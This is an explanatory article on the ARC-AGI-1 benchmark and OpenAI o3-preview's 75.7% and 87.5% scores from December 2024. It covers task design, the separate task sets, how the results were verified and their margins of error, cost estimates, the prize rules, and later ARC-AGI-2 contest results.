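# OpenAI o3's December 2024 ARC-AGI-1 scores of 75.7% and 87.5%

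## What did ARC-AGI-1 test, and where did scores stand before o3?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs contests around the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on them. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. Earlier that year GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main language model, had reached 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI never released the version of o3 tested in December, o3-preview, and the o3 it released in April 2025 is a different model.

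### A task, worked through

The puzzles form a benchmark (a fixed test that developers use to compare AI systems) called ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet, then at Google, published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The founders of the prize later added "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, and the "1" distinguishes the original from its harder successors.

Each task shows the solver a few demonstration pairs, usually about three, each with an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells. One unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver must then produce the missing output for a test input. Grids can be any size up to 30 by 30 cells, with up to ten colours. Software receives them as rows of digits, one digit per colour.

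ARC Prize's *Official Guide* gives a toy example on two-by-two grids without specifying the colours. Suppose the first input has a blue cell at the top left and three empty cells, and its output is all blue. The second input has a single red cell at the bottom left, and its output is all red. The third has a single green cell, also at the bottom left, and its output is all green. The rule is to fill the grid with whatever colour is present. The cell's position doesn't matter, because it changes between the first and second pairs and the grid still fills with the cell's colour. The test input has one yellow cell, at the bottom right, so the answer is four yellow cells. Neither that colour nor that position is used in the demonstration inputs, so a solver that copied the output of the most similar demonstration would fail.

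Real tasks require more. In one example from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a diagonal line extends until it hits a red obstacle, then rebounds. In another, the solver has to count the objects in the grid and pick the one that appears most often.

The solver has to produce the whole answer grid, including its height and width, and an answer with even one wrong cell earns nothing. It gets two attempts at each test input (Chollet at first allowed three). Some tasks have two or three test inputs, and a solver that gets one of two right earns half a point. This is presumably how a set of 100 tasks can yield a score like 75.7%.

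### What Chollet meant to measure

Chollet designed the benchmark because he objected to how AI researchers tended to measure progress, which was to track how well machines did at a particular task, such as chess. He argued that developers can make a machine skilled at any one task with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. A person has to learn chess to play it well, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program may lack that ability because its engineers did the learning.

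He instead defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test situations differ from the practised ones. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not disclosed in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

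This is why every task in ARC-AGI-1 has its own rule. If tasks shared rules, a system could learn them beforehand and the test would measure memory. Chollet also didn't want a system's developers to know the evaluation tasks, since a developer who had seen a task could write its solution into the program. People wrote most of the tasks. If a program had generated them, someone could have worked out that program and beaten the whole test at once.

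Solving the tasks still requires some starting knowledge, which Chollet tried to restrict to what psychologists think humans are born with or acquire very early. It covers objects that persist and collide, things that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. The tasks involve no language or facts about the world. Chollet reported that a typical person could solve most of them without practice.

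He thought that a program that solved the benchmark at human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this claim "highly speculative". He also acknowledged that the benchmark might have weaknesses that an unintelligent shortcut could exploit.

### Four sets of tasks

By late 2024 the benchmark had 1,000 tasks in four sets, and a score means little without the name of the set behind it.

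The 400 easier training tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks are publicly available with their answers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. AI companies take training text from GitHub, so a commercial model may have been trained on the answers before anyone tests it.

The 100 tasks in the private set have stayed unpublished since the first contest in 2020, and only a few trusted people have access to them. Contestants submit a program, the contest's machines run it on the hidden tasks, and the contestants learn their score. Each score still reveals a little about the tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) estimated in *ARC-AGI-2* that the organisers had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks over four competitions.

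Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so testers have to send the tasks there. In mid-2024 the organisers added a set of 100 more unpublished tasks for this purpose. ARC Prize's current testing policy requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but the set is called "semi-private" because ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks could still leak over time.

The organisers meant all three evaluation sets to be equally hard, but ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported evidence that they were not. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%. The organisers did not know whether the public tasks were easier or whether models and programmers had already learned from them. Chance could also have played a part, because the samples were small.

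### Two contests in 2024

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize in June 2024. The main contest ran until November on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They also ran a public leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for people who wanted to try commercial models.

| | Kaggle contest | ARC-AGI-Pub |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Private set | Public evaluation set, with a check on the semi-private set |
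| Computing | One P100 graphics chip for up to 12 hours | No fixed hardware; at most $10,000 in running costs |
| Internet | No | Yes, so commercial models could take part |
| Code | Open source, as a condition of any prize | Open source for outside submissions; commercial models could stay closed |
| Award | $600,000 for the first entry to reach 85%, plus smaller prizes | No prize; up to $2,500 back towards the cost of verification |

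People immediately complained about the limits on the Kaggle side. A P100 was an old chip, and the ban on internet access excluded GPT-4o and every other model that runs only on its maker's servers. In a post a day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) defended the computing limit because Chollet's definition of intelligence is about *efficient* learning. Without a limit, a contestant could win by brute force, using a program that tries combinations of simple grid operations (rotate, mirror, recolour) until one reproduces all the demonstrations. In the 2020 contest, the best single entry solved about 20% of the private set, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries together solved 49%, mostly with variations on this kind of search. Nearly half of the private set could therefore be solved by a method that requires little intelligence.

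The ban on internet access was meant to prevent cheating and keep the tasks from leaking. The open-source rule was meant to make progress public, and ARC Prize announced in that same post that if someone beat the benchmark privately, the contest would continue until someone else reproduced the result in the open. The organisers called the 85% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They had considered targets of 95% to 100% and settled on a figure high enough to count as a solution and low enough to allow for flaws in the tasks.

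### Scores before o3

Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020 and 2024. ARC Prize reports scores of 0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 5% for GPT-4o (2024). Chollet and colleagues estimate that developers scaled up such models by a factor of more than 10,000 over roughly the same period. Specialised programs did better, but their scores had also stalled, at 34% on the private set.

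The first big jump in scores came from using a language model to write programs. Within about a week of the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each task. His software ran them on the demonstrations, had the model revise the most promising ones, and chose an answer by a vote among the programs that worked. ARC Prize later verified his method at 43% on the semi-private set. The method was ineligible for the Kaggle contest because it needed internet access and more than 12 hours to run. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), admired the method but doubted that it performed any abstraction. She compared it to chess computers, which search through huge numbers of moves, while a good human player recognises the kind of position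 and searches very little.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first *reasoning model*. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. GPT-4o starts on its answer more or less immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a long run of intermediate tokens, its chain of thought, in which it can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and drop it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes how the company trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The model's scores improved with more of this training and with more *test-time compute*, the computing that a model uses while it works on a question. Two simple ways to increase test-time compute are to let the chain of thought run longer and to have the model attempt the same question many times and combine the attempts, for instance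 by a vote. Each full attempt is a sample, and the two o3-preview runs differed in the number of samples.

The returns on extra compute diminish quickly. On a mathematics exam, o1's accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time OpenAI multiplied the compute by the same factor, and Greenblatt had found the same pattern on ARC-AGI-1 when he varied the number of programs. ARC Prize concluded in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a single score for such a system has no objective meaning unless it is reported with the compute used.

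OpenAI's o1-preview was a modest advance on the puzzles. It scored 18% on the semi-private set, against 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took more than ten times as long, at about four minutes a task. Later versions of o1 did better. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* lists the full o1 at 32% on its high setting and o1 Pro at roughly 50%. The setting clearly matters a lot, since Chollet and colleagues report only 23.3% for o1-pro on its low setting. Still, these figures make the step to o3-preview look smaller than a comparison with GPT-4o does.

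The best results of the autumn, all below 85%, came from people who made a model adapt to each task. Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write up to 500 programs per task, kept the ones that came closest on the demonstrations, and had the model write variations on those. The model scored 14% by itself and 53.6% with this method, as ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported two days before the o3 announcement. A joint team from MIT and Cornell used test-time training, in which a model is briefly given extra training on the demonstrations of each task it has to solve. MindsAI, which had the highest score in the Kaggle contest, used the same method. It chose not to publish its code and so could not collect a prize, and first place went to the ARChitects.

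| System | Set | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Not stated | 0% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-4o | Semi-private | 5% | ARC Prize |
| o1-preview | Semi-private | 18% | ARC Prize |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | Semi-private | 43% | ARC Prize |
| MIT and Cornell | Semi-private | 47.5% | ARC Prize |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Semi-private | 53.6% | ARC Prize |
| The ARChitects | Private | 53.5% | Chollet and colleagues |
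| MindsAI | Private | 55.5% | Chollet and colleagues |

*PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, meaning that current models solve almost all of it. The benchmark was already becoming less useful as a test in December 2024. Alongside the o3 results, ARC Prize said that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set. No single system had come near that score before o3, but there were few tasks that no existing method could solve.

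## What did OpenAI and ARC Prize run, and how was it checked?

### The announcement

OpenAI announced the scores in "o3 preview & call for safety researchers", the last of its "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of short online broadcasts in December 2024. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was not launching o3 yet. Mark Chen, who led its research, went through the model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests, then introduced Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize.

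Kamradt had Altman and Chen each solve a sample puzzle before he gave the two scores. According to a machine-made transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, he said that ARC Prize had "verified" the 75.7% and that this score put o3 first on ARC-AGI-Pub. He introduced the 87.5% as "a capabilities demonstration" and called it a major milestone because it was above 85%, which he said was roughly human level.

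That comparison favored the model. The 85% comes from an earlier estimate of the average person's score on some of the training tasks, which are easier than the ones o3-preview faced, as Melanie Mitchell explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

One of the OpenAI speakers said the company had "been targeting" the benchmark for a very long time. Someone then seems to have added that OpenAI had done no specific work on it, though the transcript is garbled here. Most of what outsiders know about the test comes from a blog post ARC Prize published the same morning. In it, Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks.

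### The four runs

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks, each at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. The model made 6 attempts at each task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level.

| Set | Compute | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | Low | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
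| Semi-private (100 tasks) | High | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | Low | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | Not given |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | High | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | Not given |

(In its own table, ARC Prize labels the runs by efficiency, so "high efficiency" there means the low-compute run.)

Nearly all of the 172-fold difference in compute came from taking 1,024 samples per task instead of 6, which is about 171 times as many. Dividing the token counts for the semi-private set by the number of tasks and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second in the Kaggle contest, got about the same figure in *State of the art*.

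For the higher score, o3 made 1,018 more attempts per task, but the average attempt was not longer, so Kamradt was speaking loosely when he said on stage that the score came from asking o3 to "think longer". The score rose by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for every doubling of the number of attempts.

The AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar pointed out in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024) that an answer grid can take up to 1,800 tokens to write out. Most of the 56,000 tokens per attempt presumably went on the chain of thought.

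The times are harder to interpret. The high-compute run used 171 times as many samples per task but took only about 11 times as long, so OpenAI must have run many samples at once. But even if all six samples for a low-compute task ran at once, each would have needed to produce more than 700 tokens a second to finish in 1.3 minutes, which is very fast for a large model. One possible explanation is that several tasks ran at the same time and ARC Prize divided the total time by the number of tasks.

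The token counts on the public set don't fit the pattern. They average about 46,000 tokens per sample in the low-compute run but only 23,000 in the high-compute run. Easier tasks might explain the first figure, but not why the second is half as large, since both runs used the same tasks. The high-compute total would make sense if the model had made 512 attempts per task instead of 1,024. Chollet did not comment on the discrepancy, so it's unclear how many samples the 91.5% score took.

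### From 1,024 attempts to an answer

ARC-AGI-1 allows only two answers per test input, so OpenAI had to reduce 1,024 attempts to one or two grids. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize explained how when they announced the results. Mitchell understood the samples to be independent queries with the same prompt, with the most common answer winning. Barbadillo thought OpenAI might have used a vote like this or something more elaborate, such as showing the model all of its answers and having it choose. If the model chose, the high-compute score would reflect how well it judges answers as well as how well it finds them.

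A simple vote would be enough to explain why more samples helped. Suppose the model gets a task right in 30% of its attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails. In six attempts, the right grid comes up at least twice, and so wins the vote, about 58% of the time. In 1,024 attempts, it comes up about 300 times and is almost certain to win.

Voting doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake or never finds the rule. Some tasks were evidently like this, because o3-preview still failed 34 of the 400 public tasks in the high-compute run.

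### What "verified" meant

ARC Prize held the semi-private tasks and their answers, and says it did the testing. The model ran on OpenAI's systems. This rules out the simplest ways to inflate a score, because OpenAI did not grade its own results and could not have downloaded the unpublished answers beforehand.

ARC Prize also compares each semi-private score with the score on the public evaluation set, because a system that has memorised public tasks should do much worse on tasks it hasn't seen. Under the rule at the time, Chollet and colleagues treated a result as overfit (too closely fitted to the published tasks) if the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. The program that won the 2020 contest had a gap of 22 points. For o3-preview the gap was 7.1 points at low compute and 4.0 at high compute, so both results passed.

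This check is fairly weak. The organisers did not always enforce it as a condition of entry, since their final 2024 leaderboard includes the MIT and Cornell system, which had a gap of 15.3 points. More importantly, the check can't detect a leak of the semi-private tasks, because a model trained on both sets would do well on both and the gap would shrink. ARC Prize's current testing policy treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set is becoming exposed.

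Such a leak was possible because ARC Prize had already sent the semi-private tasks, presumably without the answers, to OpenAI's servers when it tested GPT-4o and o1-preview. There is no evidence that OpenAI kept the tasks or trained on them. But Chollet did not mention any agreement on data retention in his post on the o3-preview test, so readers had to trust that OpenAI had done neither.

Outsiders also had to trust ARC Prize on the semi-private scores, because they couldn't repeat the test. In September, by contrast, other people could run ARC Prize's test of o1-preview on the public tasks, because OpenAI had already released the model and ARC Prize had published the notebook it used.

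In December, ARC Prize released the prompt, attempts and results from its high-compute testing, so outsiders could study the answers on the public tasks. Bober-Irizar reported that o3-preview had solved 366 of 400 (91.5%) and published a visualisation of the tasks it had failed. He had no access to the model, so he had to use the smaller o1-mini to test whether enlarging a grid, without changing its rule, makes a task harder for a language model.

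The release of o3 in April 2025 did not solve this problem, because the released model was different from the one tested in December. ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that OpenAI had also indicated customers would not get the level of test-time compute used in December. The verification is therefore good evidence that a system at OpenAI returned correct answers to most of the hidden tasks, but much weaker evidence about what that system consisted of.

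### How precise is a score on 100 tasks?

Mitchell thought 100 tasks were too few to support strong conclusions, and Chollet and colleagues listed the size of the private set, also 100 tasks, among the benchmark's flaws. ARC Prize did not publish margins of error with the o3-preview scores. The margins below are rough calculations from those scores.

Suppose the semi-private tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between a score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, it is

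√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 100 tasks, this comes to about 4.3 points for the score of 75.7% and 3.3 points for the score of 87.5%. (Partial credit on tasks with several test inputs would change these figures slightly.)

The high-compute score is 2.5 points above the 85% threshold that Kamradt called a milestone, a gap of less than one standard error. On a different 100 tasks of the same difficulty, o3-preview could easily have scored below 85%. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, is roughly 81% to 94%.

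For the low-compute run, the range is about 67% to 84%. Even 67% is well above the previous best on the same tasks, Berman's 53.6%. Luck in the choice of tasks can't plausibly explain a lead that large, though it could explain why the high-compute run scored above 85% rather than below it.

The small sample also makes the comparison between the two sets less precise. The standard error of the gap is about 4.7 points at low compute and 3.6 at high compute. A measured gap of 7.1 points could therefore reflect no real difference or a difference of more than 10 points.

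Scores can vary on the same tasks because a language model's output is partly random. Bober-Irizar reran o1-mini on 57 tasks that ARC Prize had recorded it as solving, and it solved only 39 of them on the first try. In *Live blog*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied down the broadcast's slide of o3 scores, which listed o1-preview at 13% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize had reported 18% for it in September. A change in the prompt or the scoring could explain the gap, but a difference of a few points may not mean much. Pooling 1,024 attempts should even out a lot of the randomness, while pooling six would even out less.

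### What ARC Prize requires now

ARC Prize's current policy is stricter and addresses some of the weaknesses of the December test. ARC Prize now bars companies from keeping the data and limits each run on semi-private tasks to $10,000, a limit that would have ruled out the high-compute run. By default, its testers don't give models extra tools such as code execution, and they disclose any exceptions. Chollet did not say in his post whether o3 had such tools.

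ARC Prize still reports a single run rather than an average of several, so the margins of error on 100 tasks are as wide as before. Semi-private tasks could also still leak, which is one reason ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

Under the policy, ARC Prize also promises to disclose donations from AI companies and states that they do not influence which models it tests or how. It announced the first five such donations in November 2025, to fund work on a new benchmark. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models.

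Apart from any donations, ARC Prize was planning a joint project with OpenAI when it vouched for the o3 result. At the December 2024 broadcast, a year before the events described above, Kamradt congratulated OpenAI on its scores and said he was excited to work with it on ARC Prize's next benchmark. That doesn't mean ARC Prize marked the answers wrongly, and Chollet wrote the same day that he did not think o3 was AGI.

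ARC Prize announced a panel of outside academics along with the donations. Its members are now Todd Gureckis, a psychologist at New York University; Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia; and Mitchell, who, the day after the broadcast, had questioned what the o3-preview scores meant. They review ARC Prize's methods, data security and publication standards, but do not check every result.

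## What did the runs cost, and why did they not win the grand prize?

OpenAI has not published what it spent on the o3-preview runs. The dollar figures people quote all come from multiplying the number of tokens the model used by a retail price per token. ARC Prize does this for the models it tests, using published prices rather than the companies' own costs. For a model on sale, the result is roughly what a customer would have paid. But OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price, and it has twice changed which model's price it uses.

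### Three prices for the same tokens

The current estimate, from December 2025, uses the $80 per million tokens charged for o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released o3. The low-compute run on the semi-private set used 33.5 million tokens, so its estimated cost is 33.5 × $80 = $2,680, or $26.80 for each of the 100 tasks. (ARC Prize gives this as $26 in its table and $27 in the text below it.) The high-compute run used 5.7 billion tokens, so its estimated cost is 5,700 × $80 = $456,000, or $4,560 per task.

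The same arithmetic gives the two earlier estimates for the semi-private set:

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Low-compute run | Per task | High-compute run | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $2,010 | $20 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | About $600 | $20,100 | $201 | $3.4 million | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | $27 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

The price of $60 per million tokens follows from the cost ARC Prize first gave for the low-compute run on the public evaluation set, $6,677 for 111 million tokens. It was presumably o1's price. ARC Prize gave no cost for the high-compute runs, saying OpenAI had not settled the pricing, so the $3,420 in the table is only implied.

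Willison estimated that the high-compute run on the public set cost about $1.15 million, by multiplying $6,677 by 172. At the same price per token, the 9.5 billion tokens that ARC Prize listed for that run would have cost about $570,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, the same discrepancy that makes it unclear whether the model took 1,024 or 512 samples per public task.

In March 2025 ARC Prize began estimating the cost of the runs from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Its estimates rose tenfold, though the runs hadn't changed. Mike Knoop told TechCrunch, in a report that BusinessGhana republished, that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute, but that it was "still a proxy". The press rounded the new figure down, as in Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In the ARC-AGI-2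 paper, Chollet and colleagues put the two runs at $200 and $20,000 per task. The $20,000 figure doesn't match any of the three prices, and 172 times $200 would be $34,400. The paper is dated January 2026, a month after ARC Prize had cut its estimate to $4,560.

Using the $600 price may count repeated attempts twice. The 5.7 billion tokens already include all 1,024 attempts at each task. If o1-pro is expensive because it makes several attempts at a question and bills the customer for only one, its price per token also covers the unbilled attempts. The same could be true of o3-pro, which would make even $4,560 too high. On the other hand, o3-preview may have been more expensive to run than the models whose prices ARC Prize borrowed. A customer would probably have paid tens or hundreds of dollars per task for the low-compute run and thousands or tens of thousands for the high-compute one, but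 the evidence doesn't seem to support a narrower estimate.

ARC Prize also seems to have missed a row when it updated its table in December 2025. The table still lists the low-compute run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 per task, which is based on the $600 price. At the $80 price, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task. As a result, six attempts at a public task appear to cost six times as much as six attempts at a semi-private one.

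### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize ranked the 75.7% score first on ARC-AGI-Pub because the run cost less than the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. The cost is under the limit at $60 or $80 per million tokens, but at $600 it is about $20,100, twice the limit. The high-compute run is far over the limit at all three prices, and its lowest estimated cost is $342,000.

ARC Prize apparently kept the low-compute run on its leaderboard after adopting the $600 price in March 2025, even though its own new estimate put the run over the cost limit. According to a note on the leaderboard chart at the time, quoted by Sherwood News, the chart showed only systems costing less than $10,000 and omitted o3's high-compute result. The note did not mention the low-compute result. Knoop told TechCrunch that ARC Prize had kept o3 on the leaderboard, labeled "preview", until OpenAI announced a price. The December revision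 then brought the low-compute run back under the limit.

The December revision resolves the question only if the limit applies to the semi-private set alone. The low-compute runs on both sets together cost about $8,700 at $60 per million tokens, but about $11,600 at $80.

### Cheaper models, and people

In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI put its cost at roughly 1/390 of o3-preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.65 per task, compared with $4,560 for o3-preview.

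The figure depends on the $80 price, which ARC Prize had adopted that month. The gain would be about 290 times at $60 and about 2,900 times at $600, ARC Prize's estimate until 10 December. Every version of this ratio is an estimate because o3-preview, unlike GPT-5.2 Pro, had no retail price.

The apparent gain in efficiency also depends on which run is the baseline. The high-compute run was a very expensive way to gain 11.8 points, so almost any later model looks efficient next to it. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* repeats the 390-fold figure as evidence of "stark" gains in efficiency, but it also gives scores and costs for two other models that allow closer comparisons. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview matched o3-preview's 87.5% at an estimated $44.26 per task, about 100 times less than $4,560. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% at $1.47 per task, 18 times less than the $27 that o3-preview's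 low-compute run cost for a slightly lower score. Even with the $60 price, the second ratio is about 14. The cost of a given score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore fell more than tenfold in a year, but the 390-fold figure is at the top of the range.

In December 2024, Chollet compared o3's cost with what ARC Prize had paid humans, which he put at roughly $5 per task. By the current estimate, the low-compute run cost about five times that per task, and the high-compute run about 900 times. Chollet expected the gap to close fairly soon, and a year later Claude Opus 4.5 cost less than $5 per task.

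The $5 may leave out much of what the humans cost, though. In sessions that began in November 2024, Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 on volunteers. They paid each person $115 to $150 to attend a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task completed correctly. People solved about 16 test inputs per session on average, so the attendance fee adds $7 to $9 for each one. If Chollet had this arrangement in mind, the full cost of a human answer was more like $12 to $14. People would presumably have solved more ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the same time, since those are easier.

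### Why neither score could win

OpenAI did not enter the contest that carried the $600,000 grand prize, and o3-preview would have failed every condition.

| Condition | o3-preview |
|---|---|
| At least 85% on the private set | Never tested on the private set |
| No internet access | Ran on OpenAI's own servers |
| One P100 chip for up to 12 hours | $2,680 or $456,000 of computing at the current estimate |
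| Open-source code | OpenAI published neither the model nor its code |
| Entry between 11 June and 10 November 2024 | Announced on 20 December 2024 |

The choice of task set probably affected the score least. Two contest winners were scored on both hidden sets. The 2020 winner scored 20% on the private set and 17% on the semi-private set, while the ARChitects' 2024 entry scored 53.5% and 56%. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, so o3-preview may well have scored about as high on the private tasks. But its 87.5% was only 2.5 points above the 85% threshold, so it could also have fallen short.

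The computing limit was a much bigger obstacle. Chollet and colleagues valued the computing available to a contest entry at about $10. At the current estimate, the low-compute run cost about 270 times that and scored below 85%, while the high-compute run cost about 46,000 times as much and scored above 85%. These estimates use retail prices, which include any profit OpenAI makes, so the true ratios may be lower. The high-compute run would also have broken the time limit, because 100 tasks at 13.8 minutes each would take 23 hours, even on OpenAI's hardware.

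ARC Prize set these conditions to reward efficient learning, keep the private tasks secret and make progress public. An estimate that Chollet and colleagues made around the time of the o3 announcement gives some support for a computing limit. They thought a method like Greenblatt's, which has GPT-4o write and debug programs, could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks. This is a long extrapolation from the few thousand programs Greenblatt used. If it is even roughly right, someone could have paid for enough computing to score 85% with a model that managed 5% by itself. Whether o3-preview's high-compute run was much cheaper than this brute-force approach depends on the token price. At $600 per million tokens, the run cost $3.4 million, which is in the same range, while at $80 it cost much less.

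The o3-preview result strengthened the old complaint that these conditions keep out the strongest systems. The best contest score was 55.5% when OpenAI announced 87.5%, so anyone following only the contest would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

ARC-AGI-Pub deals with that problem, since o3-preview's score appeared there. But a leaderboard without a prize doesn't persuade companies to publish their methods, and the prize money probably couldn't have either. At the current estimate, OpenAI's high-compute run on the semi-private set alone would have cost three quarters of the $600,000 prize. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that smaller prizes would not get well-funded startups and large companies to share their work, and MindsAI had already given up prize money to keep its code private.

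### What happened to the prize

ARC Prize had promised to keep the contest going if someone beat the benchmark privately. It ran the contest again in 2025 but switched to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, which meant nobody could win the grand prize on the original tasks any more. Chollet and colleagues had started work on the new set in late 2021, so the switch was not a reaction to o3-preview.

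For 2025, ARC Prize raised the grand prize to $700,000 and kept the 85% threshold. It doubled the computing power to four L4 chips, which it valued at about $50 per entry. The rules still excluded systems that depended on outside servers, and now listed o3 as an example. Teams also had to publish their code before they saw their final scores, so a team could no longer learn that it had won and then keep its method private.

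Nobody came close to 85%. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per task, and MindsAI, which published its solution this time, came third with 12.64%. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% accuracy on puzzles of this kind, but that efficiency would take "fundamental science and new ideas".

Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

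Chen would have received the top award even with a lower score. The organisers were retiring ARC-AGI-2 from the contest, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* stated in advance that the best entry would win the grand prize regardless of score, with $425,000 for first place. It also offered a separate $200,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Faisal reports instead that the four teams shared $150,000, so the organisers apparently changed the terms during the year. Chen beat the original threshold by more than six points, on harder puzzles than those given to o3-preview.

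*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). To fit the model onto only four L4 chips, Frieder removed some of its components and stored many of the remaining parameters at three bits each. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately, writing and testing programs, and a final step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The whole run takes up to 12 hours, without internet access.

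Large language models can therefore now enter the contest despite the ban on internet access, as long as their makers have released them for anyone to run. At ARC Prize's 2025 valuation of about $50 for the use of four L4 chips, Frieder's system cost about a fortieth of the lowest of the three estimates for o3-preview's low-compute run.

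## What did the scores show about o3?

### A breakthrough, but not AGI

Chollet thought the scores showed a real change in what AI could do. In ARC Prize's announcement, he wrote that o3, unlike earlier language models, could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the same result.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, did not call o3 AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks and because early tests suggested that it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where he expected a smart person to score over 95%. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

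*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) is more generous. In a passage evidently added after the announcement, it calls o3 "at least, a form of AGI", while conceding that o3 makes strange mistakes. The disagreement is mostly about what "AGI" means. Both sides accept that o3 solved new puzzles and failed at things most people find easy.

### One long search, or many attempts?

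Chollet thinks ordinary language models store millions of small "programs" learned from human text and retrieve whichever one fits the prompt. In his view, they fail on puzzles with new rules because they have no matching program to retrieve. He guessed that o3 could combine old programs into a new one, written as a chain of thought. He suggested that it searched through many possible chains, backing out of bad ones, while a second model, the evaluator, judged which were promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which looks ahead through possible moves. He said clearly that he was speculating.

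Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in Interconnects that o3 did no such search. He thought it was a single language model, trained with more reinforcement learning than o1 and probably larger, that wrote each chain of thought from start to finish. In his account, OpenAI then sampled it many times and took the most common answer. OpenAI employees had described o3 in similar terms, and it came only three months after o1, so a scaled-up o1 was the simplest explanation.

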